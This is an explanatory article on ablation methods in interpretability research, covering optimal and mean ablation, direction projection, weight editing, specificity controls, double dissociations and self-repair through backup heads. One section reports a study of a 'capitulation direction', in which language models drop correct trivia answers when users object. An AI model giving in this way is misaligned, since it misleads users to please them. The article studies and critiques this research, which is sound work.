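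Li and Janson compared noise with a constant in causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls facts. The researcher uses one or the other to hide the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restores one part of the network to its normal activations, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. In GPT-2 XL, the intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise with three times the normal spread lowered this to 12.3%, and a trained constant lowered it to 8.7%.

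The constant also localized recovery more sharply than noise did. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Around the middle layers, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Li and Janson trained the constant to maximize recovery, which partly explains its higher peak but not its lower recovery elsewhere.

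### Optimal ablation

Since some constants do less harm than others, Li and Janson proposed searching for the best one. Their 2024 paper is the origin of optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant a* that minimises the expected loss:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X, h := a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the intact network's prediction on input X, and M(X, h := a) is its prediction with the activation fixed at a. L measures how far apart these two predictions are, without reference to the correct answers, and E is the average over the task's inputs. No general formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the procedure used to train a network's weights, which stay fixed here.

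Let g(a) be the expected loss when the component is replaced with a constant a, and let a* be the constant that minimizes it. By definition, g(a*) is no greater than g(a) for any other constant, including zero and the mean. Resampling inserts a random value that is independent of the current input, so its expected loss is an average of g over the values drawn, which also cannot be less than g(a*). This argument does not apply to added noise or counterfactual ablation, because their replacement values depend on the current input and can still carry information about it.

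So if zero ablation causes a greater loss than a*, the excess cannot come from missing information, because a* supplies no information about the current input either. The excess is spoofing. Li and Janson measured its size for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task:

| Method | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
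|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation and two thirds of the loss under mean ablation were avoidable. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson regard as the best of the older methods when suitable pairs of inputs exist.

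The gap persists for whole circuits. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 connections between components and ablated the rest, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. They also compared circuits found by search with the one Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-found one. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had losses 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the older methods penalise a good circuit for spoofing by everything outside it. The inference is reasonable but assumes that the hand-found circuit was good.

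Optimal ablation can hide a component's importance because the constant is fitted to the task and can supply whatever the task always needs. If "Mary" were the right answer in every test sentence, a* could push the output towards "Mary", and a head that was essential for finding the name would appear useless. A low loss therefore shows that the network can do the task without the component's information about individual inputs, though it may still need a constant output from the component. Fitting constants for hundreds of components at once is also a mild form of retraining, so some of the recovered performance may come from the fitting. The bound applies only to the average of the loss that the researcher minimised, so a different constant might preserve more of the logit margin.

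Later researchers have mostly used optimal ablation as one option among several. Mueller and colleagues include it as a baseline in their benchmark. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses the idea for pruning, the permanent removal of parts of a network to make it smaller. It avoids gradient descent by approximating the loss with a quadratic curve, which gives a formula for the constant:

constant = curvature-weighted average of the activation − (total slope ÷ total curvature)

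The slope and curvature describe how the loss on each example changes as the activation moves away from its normal value, so examples on which the loss rises steeply count for more in the average. For the neuron with values 5, 6 and 7, the slopes are zero and the curvatures are equal, so the formula returns 6. The method then prunes the units with the smallest predicted increase in loss.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested circuits more strictly by checking whether they make the same mistakes as the full model. Replacing everything outside the circuit with jointly trained constants brought some circuits closer to the model on Docstring, a task about completing code documentation, but large gaps remained on the "Mary and John" task. A constant that minimises average disagreement can still leave the ablated network disagreeing with the intact one on inputs the intact one gets wrong.

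### Projecting out a direction

Information is often spread over many neurons, so researchers also ablate a direction in the space of activations. If v is the vector at some point in the network and u is a direction of length 1, then v·u is the amount of v that lies along u. To project out the direction, subtract that amount:

v' = v − (v·u)u

When v is the residual stream, setting v·u to zero tests whether later layers depend on the information along u, whichever components wrote it. This is zero ablation of a single number, so it has the same weakness. If v·u normally lies between 5 and 7, setting it to zero gives later layers an unusual input. The remedy is again to use the average instead, as Li and Janson did in one of their experiments.

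Projection has a further side effect, since it shortens the vector. *Centered Ablation* (2026) gives the exact relation, where κ is the cosine of the angle between v and u:

length of v' = length of v × √(1 − κ²)

If κ is 0.6, the new vector has 0.8 times the old length. Normalisation then restores the standard size, so everything that remains grows by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. At the last layer this multiplies all the logits by the same factor, as *Centered Ablation* shows, so the most probable token doesn't change. The logit margin grows by that factor too, which hides part of the damage. For example, a margin that the ablation had cut to 2.0 would be measured as 2.5. In earlier layers the enlarged remainder passes through nonlinear components, so the effect has no such simple form.

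### Editing the weights

All the methods so far change activations during a run. A researcher can instead change the weights, so that the component is missing from every later run. If a head multiplies its activation h by an output matrix W, removing the direction u from the matrix gives

W' = W − (Wu)uᵀ

The head then adds W'h, which is Wh minus one term, (u·h)Wu. This tests what a permanently altered model would do.

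*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* examines how such edits relate to activation patching. The theory assumes that each component adds its own contribution to a score, and that the sign of the score decides the answer. Take two components that each contribute +1 on input A and −½ on input B:

- On A the score is 1 + 1 = 2, and on B it is −½ − ½ = −1. Both answers are right.
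- *Patch one component on B with its value from A.* The score becomes 1 − ½ = +½, so the answer flips.
- *Ablate one component on B.* The score becomes 0 − ½ = −½, so the answer stays the same.

Patching changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions on the two inputs, which is 1.5 here. Ablation changes it by the component's contribution on the current input, which is 0.5 here. Either effect can be large when the other is small, so a component can seem decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation even without self-repair or measurement error.

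The difference between patching and the weight edit seems to come mostly from the replacement value, although the theory presents it as a difference between activations and weights. In this additive model, any intervention on one component changes the score by the replacement value minus the normal value. Patching uses the value from the other input, and the weight edit uses zero. The same paper proves that, for a single component, editing the weights and projecting the same direction out of the activation give identical results. In its experiments the two differed by at most 0.000008 logits, which is rounding error.

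The equivalence covers one component at a time. Ablating a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, which changes the MLP's contribution. The sum of their separate effects therefore no longer predicts the result of removing both. The paper's evidence comes from five small transformers, each with four layers and a vocabulary of ten tokens. They had to look up the value paired with a key. A marker showed whether the displayed token was the key or a scrambled version that the network first had to unscramble. In one network, ablating a single head caused it to unscramble 93% of the keys that were not scrambled. Ablating the same head together with its layer's MLP produced the opposite error, and the network treated 97.7% of the scrambled keys as if they were not scrambled.

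The paper then tested 39 configurations, covering every combination of the components it had identified in the five networks. For each, it measured the gap in logits between the theory's prediction and the edited network, and how often the theory predicted the network's answer. Larger gaps went with worse predictions (a rank correlation of −0.83). The first 14 configurations had also suggested a threshold, because the theory succeeded below 6.78 logits and failed above 9.95, and no configuration fell in between. The same rule failed nine times across all 39 configurations, and seven of them fell between those two values. The paper withdrew the threshold but kept the correlation.

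This evidence comes from tiny networks on an artificial task. A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), extends the mathematics to components in different layers and tests it on a pretrained model. The original paper describes the results as mixed.

### Which claims each method supports

A claim of necessity is easier to refute than to confirm. If the loss stays low under zero, mean or resample ablation, it would also stay low under optimal ablation, which can only do better. Low loss under any of the three cruder methods is therefore enough to show that the network does not need the component's information about individual inputs. If the loss is high, these methods cannot show whether the cause was missing information or a strange replacement value.

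The table applies to one frozen network on the tested inputs, with its other components free to compensate.

| Method | If the behaviour breaks | If the behaviour survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The network fails when the component outputs nothing, possibly because zero is a strange value | The network needs nothing that the component writes |
| Mean | The network needs the activation to vary with the input, or the mean is a strange value | It does not need that variation, but may need the constant part |
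| Resampling | The network needs the right activation, or the wrong one misleads it | The activation need not match the input |
| Counterfactual | The behaviour depends on what differs between the matched inputs | It does not need that difference, but may need what the inputs share |
| Added noise | The behaviour is sensitive to disturbance here | Very little, since the original information may have got through |
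| Optimal | No constant keeps the loss low, so the network needs information about individual inputs | It does not need that information, but may need a constant output |
| Projecting out a direction | The network needs what lies along the direction, or zero is a strange value there | It needs nothing along that direction |
| Editing the weights | The altered model fails, with the same doubt about zero | The altered model works without the removed part |

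A claim that a component is necessary because of the information it carries about the input is therefore safest when optimal ablation also breaks the behaviour. *Criterion I1 — Necessity* requires a drop under two methods, but this helps less if the methods share a weakness. Zero ablation and heavy noise can both push an activation far outside its normal range, so a drop under both adds little evidence. Pairing zero ablation with optimal ablation gives much stronger evidence, because optimal ablation uses a fitted constant, which removes the avoidable part of the damage that makes zero ablation hard to interpret.

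## Telling a specific role from general damage

A well-chosen replacement value removes much of the harm from strange inputs, but a component can still pass a necessity test just because every task needs it. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a web page that applies standards from neuroscience to interpretability, gives the example of the residual stream in the first layer. Ablating it harms the "Mary and John" task, but it also harms arithmetic, grammar and everything else.

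A component is specific to a behaviour if ablating it harms that behaviour much more than it harms others. A developer who wants to disable one dangerous capability needs a component that is specific to that capability as well as necessary for it, since ablating a component that every behaviour depends on would ruin the whole model.

### What to compare the ablation with

Each of the usual controls rules out a different explanation for a drop in performance.

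| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random components, equal in number | Losing that many components does this much harm, whichever they are |
| Random components of the same type, from the same layers | Ablating anything in those layers does this much harm |
| A disturbance of the same size | Any equally large change to the residual stream does this much harm |
| A second behaviour | Every task needs the component |
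| General fluency | The ablated model can no longer produce sensible text |
| A component that failed an earlier validation test | The procedure changes the behaviour whatever its target |

The weakest control is ablating an equal number of random components. Most heads contribute little to any one task, so ablating a set chosen for its large effect will usually do more harm than ablating a random set, even if the chosen heads serve every task. One random set may also be unrepresentative, so it is better to draw a hundred and count how many do at least as much harm as the circuit when ablated.

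The size of a disturbance is the length of h' − h, the replacement value minus the normal activation. Suppose ablating a circuit's heads moves the residual stream by 12 units on average, and ablating random heads moves it by 3. The circuit's larger effect might then come from the larger disturbance. To check, the researcher can choose control heads whose ablation also moves the stream by about 12 units, or add a random vector of length 12 at the same layer. This control can be too strict. A component may write a large vector because it contributes most to the behavior, and the only heads that match it may also be important.

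To check fluency, the researcher can measure how well the ablated model predicts ordinary text, or count how often its answers get stuck in repetition. A model can pass both checks and still have lost several specific abilities, so these checks do not replace testing a second behaviour.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects mental abilities, use dissociations as standard evidence that a brain region has a specific role. Damage to region A produces a single dissociation if it impairs one task much more than another. If damage to region B mainly impairs the other task, the two results form a double dissociation.

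Suppose that ablating circuit A costs a model 40 points of accuracy on a names task and 5 on arithmetic. Circuit A looks specific to names, but the names task might just be fragile, so that any damage would hurt it first. Ablating a second circuit, B, which supposedly handles arithmetic, separates the two possibilities:

| Points of accuracy lost | Names | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 40 | 5 |
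| Ablate B, if the names task is just fragile | 30 | 4 |
| Ablate B, if the circuits have different roles | 5 | 35 |

The numbers for A are the same in both cases, so testing A alone on these tasks cannot show which case holds.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* quantifies this comparison with the specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated minus the average accuracy it loses when the other tasks' circuits are ablated. If the circuits have different roles, the gaps are 40 − 5 = 35 for names and 35 − 5 = 30 for arithmetic. If the names task is just fragile, the gaps are 40 − 30 = 10 for names and 4 − 5 = −1 for arithmetic. Both losses in each gap are measured on the same task, so the task's general fragility cancels out.

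With more circuits, the table becomes a grid, which *The Neuroscience Lens* calls a dissociation matrix. A circuit is a shared resource if ablating it harms performance on every task. If performance on a task drops whichever circuit is ablated, that task may depend on processing spread across much of the network. According to the same page, most circuit evaluations stop at a single dissociation.

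### Plaut's undivided network

Neuropsychologists have often concluded from double dissociations that the brain has a separate module for each task. In one such dissociation, one patient could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced the same pattern in a neural network that had no module for either kind of word.

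The network learned to pronounce 40 words by mapping letters to meaning and then meaning to sound. Extra "clean-up" units fed back into the meaning layer and helped it settle on the right meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so the clean-up units helped more with them. Cutting connections from the letters mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete ones, even though both sets of connections were involved in reading both kinds of word.

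Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replied that the dispute is mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, so the opposite effects of damaging them are unsurprising. Ablation studies can use the same reasoning if they treat a double dissociation only as evidence that two sets of components contribute differently to two tasks. It does not show that either set is devoted to one task, or that the network is divided according to the researcher's task labels.

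A double dissociation may also be an accident. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, by Juola and Plunkett (2000), argues that apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network can be the two tails of a bell curve of performance. Given enough random lesions, some will happen to hurt one task more and some the other. Bullinaria found that small networks are especially prone to this, because a single unit can carry so much of an output that it acts as a module. When he made the networks larger, the double dissociations became single ones, though avoiding the problem could take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required.

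Bullinaria also built an exception, a network with 100 hidden units that learned regular items, which followed a common rule, and irregular items, which appeared about 30 times as often. Light damage mainly impaired the regular items, while heavy damage mainly impaired the irregular ones. Two lesions of different severity could therefore produce a double dissociation within one system, so comparisons are safest between circuits whose ablation does similar overall harm.

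Damage during learning can also mislead. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained one type of network to form the past tense of English verbs. A version that learned with 80% of its connections missing got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular verbs right. A version that often failed to detect the regular ending during learning got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular verbs right. This is a serious problem when comparing patients with developmental disorders. It is less serious for ablation, because both interventions start from the same trained network. The researcher can also repeat them on new inputs and compare them with ablations of many random sets of components, which addresses most of the concern that a result is accidental.

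### Six tasks and their circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested specificity on five models with up to about four billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and one of Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the "Mary and John" task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard.

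For each of 1,000 examples per task, the study estimated every component's importance and selected the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. The study then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. It tested circuits of whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and circuits of single MLP neurons. It estimated importance with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which approximate activation patching without a separate run for each component.

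| Circuit | Share of an example's list found in the task circuit (median) | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

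Necessity is again the extra accuracy lost compared with ablating a random control set, but this test uses zero ablation and expresses the loss as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. The EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLPs passed easily. But ablating another task's circuit harmed a task almost as much as ablating its own, with a difference of only 0.7 points. The neuron circuits were far more specific to their tasks but inconsistent, because few of the neurons that mattered for one example mattered for most of the others.

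Mean ablation led to the same conclusions. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97, so the lack of specificity is unlikely to have come from using zero as the replacement value.

The circuits' contents explain much of the result. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition included all 28 of the model's MLPs. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 MLPs, the list for an average example included 20 to 24 of them, depending on the task. Circuits that each contain most of the MLPs are almost certain to overlap, and ablating any of them removes much of the model's general-purpose computation. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against these large, automatically selected circuits than against a small set of heads such as the name movers.

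It also casts doubt on the necessity scores. The study drew its random controls from outside the circuit and describes them as matched for the number and type of components. But if a circuit contains all 28 MLPs, none are left for the control, so the test partly compares ablating MLPs with ablating heads. The controls also weren't matched for layer or size of disturbance. The neuron circuits avoid the mismatch in type, since every unit is an MLP neuron and hundreds of thousands remain outside the circuit.

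To look for task-specific parts inside the overlapping circuits, the study split each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive components, this time keeping only components that were on the list for every example. Ablating the shared components did the most harm on every task except addition. Only addition had clearly task-specific components. Ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as their own.

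In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One head gave 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the body of the prompt, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. Every task may well need these shared components, although the study did not analyse what the MLPs do.

A failed necessity test can also mislead. In the "Mary and John" task, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The study also built circuits in Gemma 2 2B from features, which are directions that a separate network learns to break activations into simpler parts. Ablating the 256 features common to at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. The study concludes that the common features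 encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A circuit built from components the examples share would then omit those that select the name.

### A direction for giving in to the user

A control can also test the intervention itself. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction in the residual stream that makes a model abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They tested five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) and three Llama models (1 to 8 billion). Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568, received one of four types of objection, such as "Are you certain about that?" or an appeal to an expert, and answered again. A "flip" is a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

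To find a candidate direction, they took questions on which a model flipped after some objections and held firm after others. They subtracted the average activation before holding firm from the average before flipping, question by question, and averaged the differences. The direction then had to pass a validation gate that they had fixed before collecting data:

- On questions left out when fitting it, the direction had to separate flips from holds with an AUROC of at least 0.70. AUROC is the probability that a random flip scores higher than a random hold, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
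- The score also had to exceed the average for shuffled labels by more than two standard deviations.

Only the three largest models passed: Qwen 7B (0.778), Qwen 14B (0.720) and Llama 8B (0.710). As a check on the method, the same procedure was used to find a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one. That direction scored 1.000 in all eight models.

Aamir and Bin Adil then projected the direction out at every layer in three of the models, using new questions. The direction from Qwen 1.5B had failed the gate and served as the negative control.

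| Model | Gate | Flips before ablation | Change in flips, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen 7B | Passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 8B | Passed | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

They conclude that the ablation in Qwen 7B removed a specific mechanism, because the same intervention on a rejected direction did nothing. This negative control is too weak to support that conclusion. Its interval includes −4.8, the whole effect found in Qwen 7B, so removing the rejected direction may have had just as large an effect. The control also comes from a different model, which may respond differently to having any direction removed. A random or rejected direction in Qwen 7B, matched for how much it changes the residual stream, would have been a much better control.

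The result for Llama 8B is more informative, because its interval excludes an effect of −4.8. But the Llama 8B direction had passed the gate, so passing does not guarantee a causal effect. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that the deciding factor is how far a direction exceeds the gate's threshold. Three models are too few to establish this, and Aamir and Bin Adil postponed the ablation of Qwen 14B, which would have added a fourth, because of its cost.

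The ablation could also have reduced flipping in Qwen 7B by affecting something other than its tendency to give in. The model withdrew its answer without giving another about as often as before (2.0% to 1.5%), so it was not just dodging the question more often. But a model that was less influenced by anything the user said would also flip less. Testing whether the ablated model still accepted valid corrections would separate these explanations. The comparison also includes only questions that the model initially answered correctly both with and without the ablation, so it cannot reveal damage to factual recall.

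With an effect of under five points, small choices in measurement matter. Aamir and Bin Adil list five that changed their results:

- Running the model in either of two common 16-bit number formats, instead of 32-bit, changed the verdict on about one conversation in ten.
- Counting withdrawn answers as flips could reverse a comparison. In Qwen 1.5B, emotional objections caused fewer flips than simple disagreement (an odds ratio of 0.41), but appeared more disruptive once withdrawals counted too (1.47, though this was not statistically significant).
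- Some objections did not ask the model to reconsider, and models responded to the wording instead. Told that its friends disagreed, a model might reply that it had no friends. Such replies made up 50 to 99% of apparent withdrawals.
- The software for intervening on activations made Llama 8B repeat itself in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% in the usual software. It did so equally often with and without the ablation, 94 times each. Comparing the ablated model with the usual software would have made the ablation look responsible.
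- The two-standard-deviation threshold failed when they scanned hundreds of attention heads, because some heads' scores on shuffled labels varied widely. The best head in Qwen 7B scored 0.840, which beat a threshold of 0.821 that allowed for searching all 784 heads, but failed its own individual threshold of 0.924.

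## How other components compensate within the same run

The controls for general damage help prevent overinterpreting a large drop in performance, but a small drop can also mislead, because other components may compensate for the ablated one. This self-repair hid most of the effect of ablating the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, even though every weight was frozen.

### Repair without learning

Ablating a component changes the residual stream that later components read, so their outputs can change even though their weights are frozen.

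Suppose component A adds 2.0 to the margin, and a later component B adds 1.5 minus 0.7 times whatever A wrote:

| | A writes | B writes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1 | 2.1 |
| A ablated | 0 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

Removing A takes away 2.0, but the margin falls by only 0.6. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow two terms from causal inference for these numbers. The direct effect (2.0) is the change when every other component stays at its normal value. The total effect (0.6) is the change when later components are free to react. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

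self-repair = change in the output − change in the component's direct contribution

Here the difference is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. For the name movers in the rerun by Gong and colleagues, it is −0.284 − (−2.519) = 2.235, so the rest of the network offset 89% of the loss.

The result can also be negative. If later components depended on A's output, ablating A removes more than A's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. McGrath and colleagues had expected breakage to be normal, with the total effect at least as large as the direct effect.

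### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backup heads in 2022, suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so training would favor a network that has backups.

McGrath and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect on the top-scoring token before and after the ablation.

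In most layers and on most prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. In two detailed examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Around the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensation.

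So dropout is not required for self-repair, though it may still contribute in models that use it, such as GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary text rather than a narrow factual recall task. They used up to a million tokens per model and tested several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. The loss of the same head could be mostly offset on one token and hardly at all on another, and on some tokens the model did better without it. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation score by assuming that self-repair hid a fixed share of the effect.

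### Backups, rescaling and anti-erasure

At least three different things produce self-repair, and they have different implications for necessity.

The first is a real backup, where another component starts performing the ablated component's function. Head 10.6, one of the documented backup heads in GPT-2 small, already directs 29% of its attention to the right name in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the margin. Ablating the name movers raises its contribution to 0.21.

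The second is normalisation. An ablation usually shortens the residual stream, and normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. If the model divides the stream by S in the intact run and by S' after the ablation,

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of that, and S/S' is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have come back, although no other component changed its output.

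The replacement value affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that S/S' exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head, which has only the final normalisation after it, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they had to cap extreme values to get a usable figure, and they treat it as a rough indication.

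The third is anti-erasure. For example, a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later MLP that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, even though the network contains no backup. In this case the head's direct effect of 1.0 is misleading, because its net contribution was 0.3 before the ablation.

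McGrath and colleagues found both backups and anti-erasure in their model. Attention layers did more of the compensating after early ablations, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs that subtracted less. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the MLP response to a few neurons. After they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the final layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The responsive neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a researcher can't ablate one fixed set of repair neurons along with the head.

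Two of these mechanisms seem to be at work in the name-mover circuit. Gong and colleagues measured each group's direct contribution to the margin before and after setting the name movers to zero:

| Heads | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.567 | +1.680 | +1.113 |
| 133 remaining heads | −0.773 | +0.392 | +1.165 |

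The eight backup heads tripled their contribution but supplied slightly less of the compensation than heads that had not been labelled as backups. The unlabelled heads include the two that lower the right name's score. Those two probably had less to suppress once the name movers were gone, which would be anti-erasure. Rushing and Nanda note that earlier work had already explained part of the backup behaviour this way.

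### Why networks do this

It is odd that networks are robust to damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, and so favours networks that still work without them. Rushing and Nanda prefer what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a provisional answer and each layer corrects whatever error remains in it. On this account, a later head that can move the name does so only when the earlier head is missing and the error is still there.

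Rushing and Nanda have some evidence for this. When they copied the name movers' residual stream input into the backups' input, the backups began moving names too. They also found heads whose contribution shrinks when a copy of their own output is added to their input, as if the job were already done. But some basic heads, such as previous-token heads, do not seem to be repaired. Rushing and Nanda also warn that some self-repair may be an accident of the unusual activations that ablation creates, rather than something training selected for.

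### Ablating components together

If a backup hides the effect of ablating a component, the obvious test is to remove both. Gong and colleagues compared the margin lost by ablating each head alone, added up, with the margin lost by ablating them together:

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

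Removing all eleven heads together reduces the margin by 1.9 times the sum of the reductions from removing them separately, whereas for random sets of the same size the two figures are roughly equal. Neither group looks important while the other is present. Even so, about half of the original margin of 2.57 remains after removing all eleven, so these heads are not jointly necessary for preferring "Mary".

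This test was only possible because Wang and colleagues had already identified the backups. Gong and colleagues' preprint, from July 2026, proposes a way to find them, called conditional co-ablation. It starts from a set S of components already known to matter, here the name movers, and scores every other head u by how much more its ablation matters once S is gone:

effect of u with S present = logits of the intact network − logits without u

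effect of u with S removed = logits without S − logits without S and u

score = size of the second effect − size of the first

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over the prompts. Shifting all the logits equally doesn't change this measure, since it leaves the probabilities the same, and computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Scoring all 141 heads outside S takes 283 ablated configurations.

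A head can have a large effect after S is removed because it already had one before. The subtraction accounts for this by giving a score of zero to any head whose effect is the same in both conditions.

### What measurements on the intact network can miss

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are undetectable from measurements of single components in the intact network. Let q be 1 if the name movers are present and 0 if they are not. Let b be the activation of a backup and n the activation of an irrelevant head, both normally 1. The network's support for the right answer is

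support = q + (1 − q) × b

| | Name movers present | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Backup ablated (b = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant head ablated (n = 0) | 1 | 1 |

With the name movers present, the two heads have the same activation, and ablating either one doesn't change the output. Gradients don't distinguish them either, because a small change in b or n has no effect on the output. Any score calculated from these three measurements must therefore be the same for both heads. The heads differ only in the right-hand column.

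The proof does not cover measurements that compare components with each other. Gong and colleagues ranked heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers across prompts, and recovered the known backups nearly as well as with their own method. A perfectly dormant backup is also an extreme case, since the real backups together contribute 0.567 to the intact model's margin.

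A second result describes what the score picks up. The interaction between two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. In the table above, ablating the name movers alone does nothing, ablating the backup alone does nothing, and ablating both removes 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Larger groups can have interactions of their own, beyond those of the pairs inside them. For any head u,

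effect of u with S removed − effect of u with S present = sum of all interactions between u and members of S

With three name movers, this sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Conditional co-ablation measures only their total, so it can't show which name mover a head backs up. If the terms cancelled out, the head would score zero.

### How well it finds the backups

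The eight documented backups provide a known answer to test against. AUC (also called AUROC) measures how well the backups are ranked above other heads.

| How the heads are ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect with the name movers removed, nothing subtracted | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

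As a control, Gong and colleagues also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. Using these sets as S gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to how much damage was done. Normalisation does not explain the result either, because the AUC rose to 0.983 when they fixed the normalisation factors at their intact values.

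Despite the high AUC, only four of the top eight heads were documented backups. One likely reason is that the score subtracts squared effect sizes, which favours heads that already had some effect. A head whose effect grows from 1.0 to 1.2 scores 1.44 − 1.00 = 0.44, while a dormant head whose effect grows from 0 to 0.5 scores only 0.25. Dividing the two effect sizes instead of subtracting their squares put nearly six of the eight backups in the top eight. Gong and colleagues kept the subtraction because it fits their interaction formula and avoids dividing by numbers close to zero.

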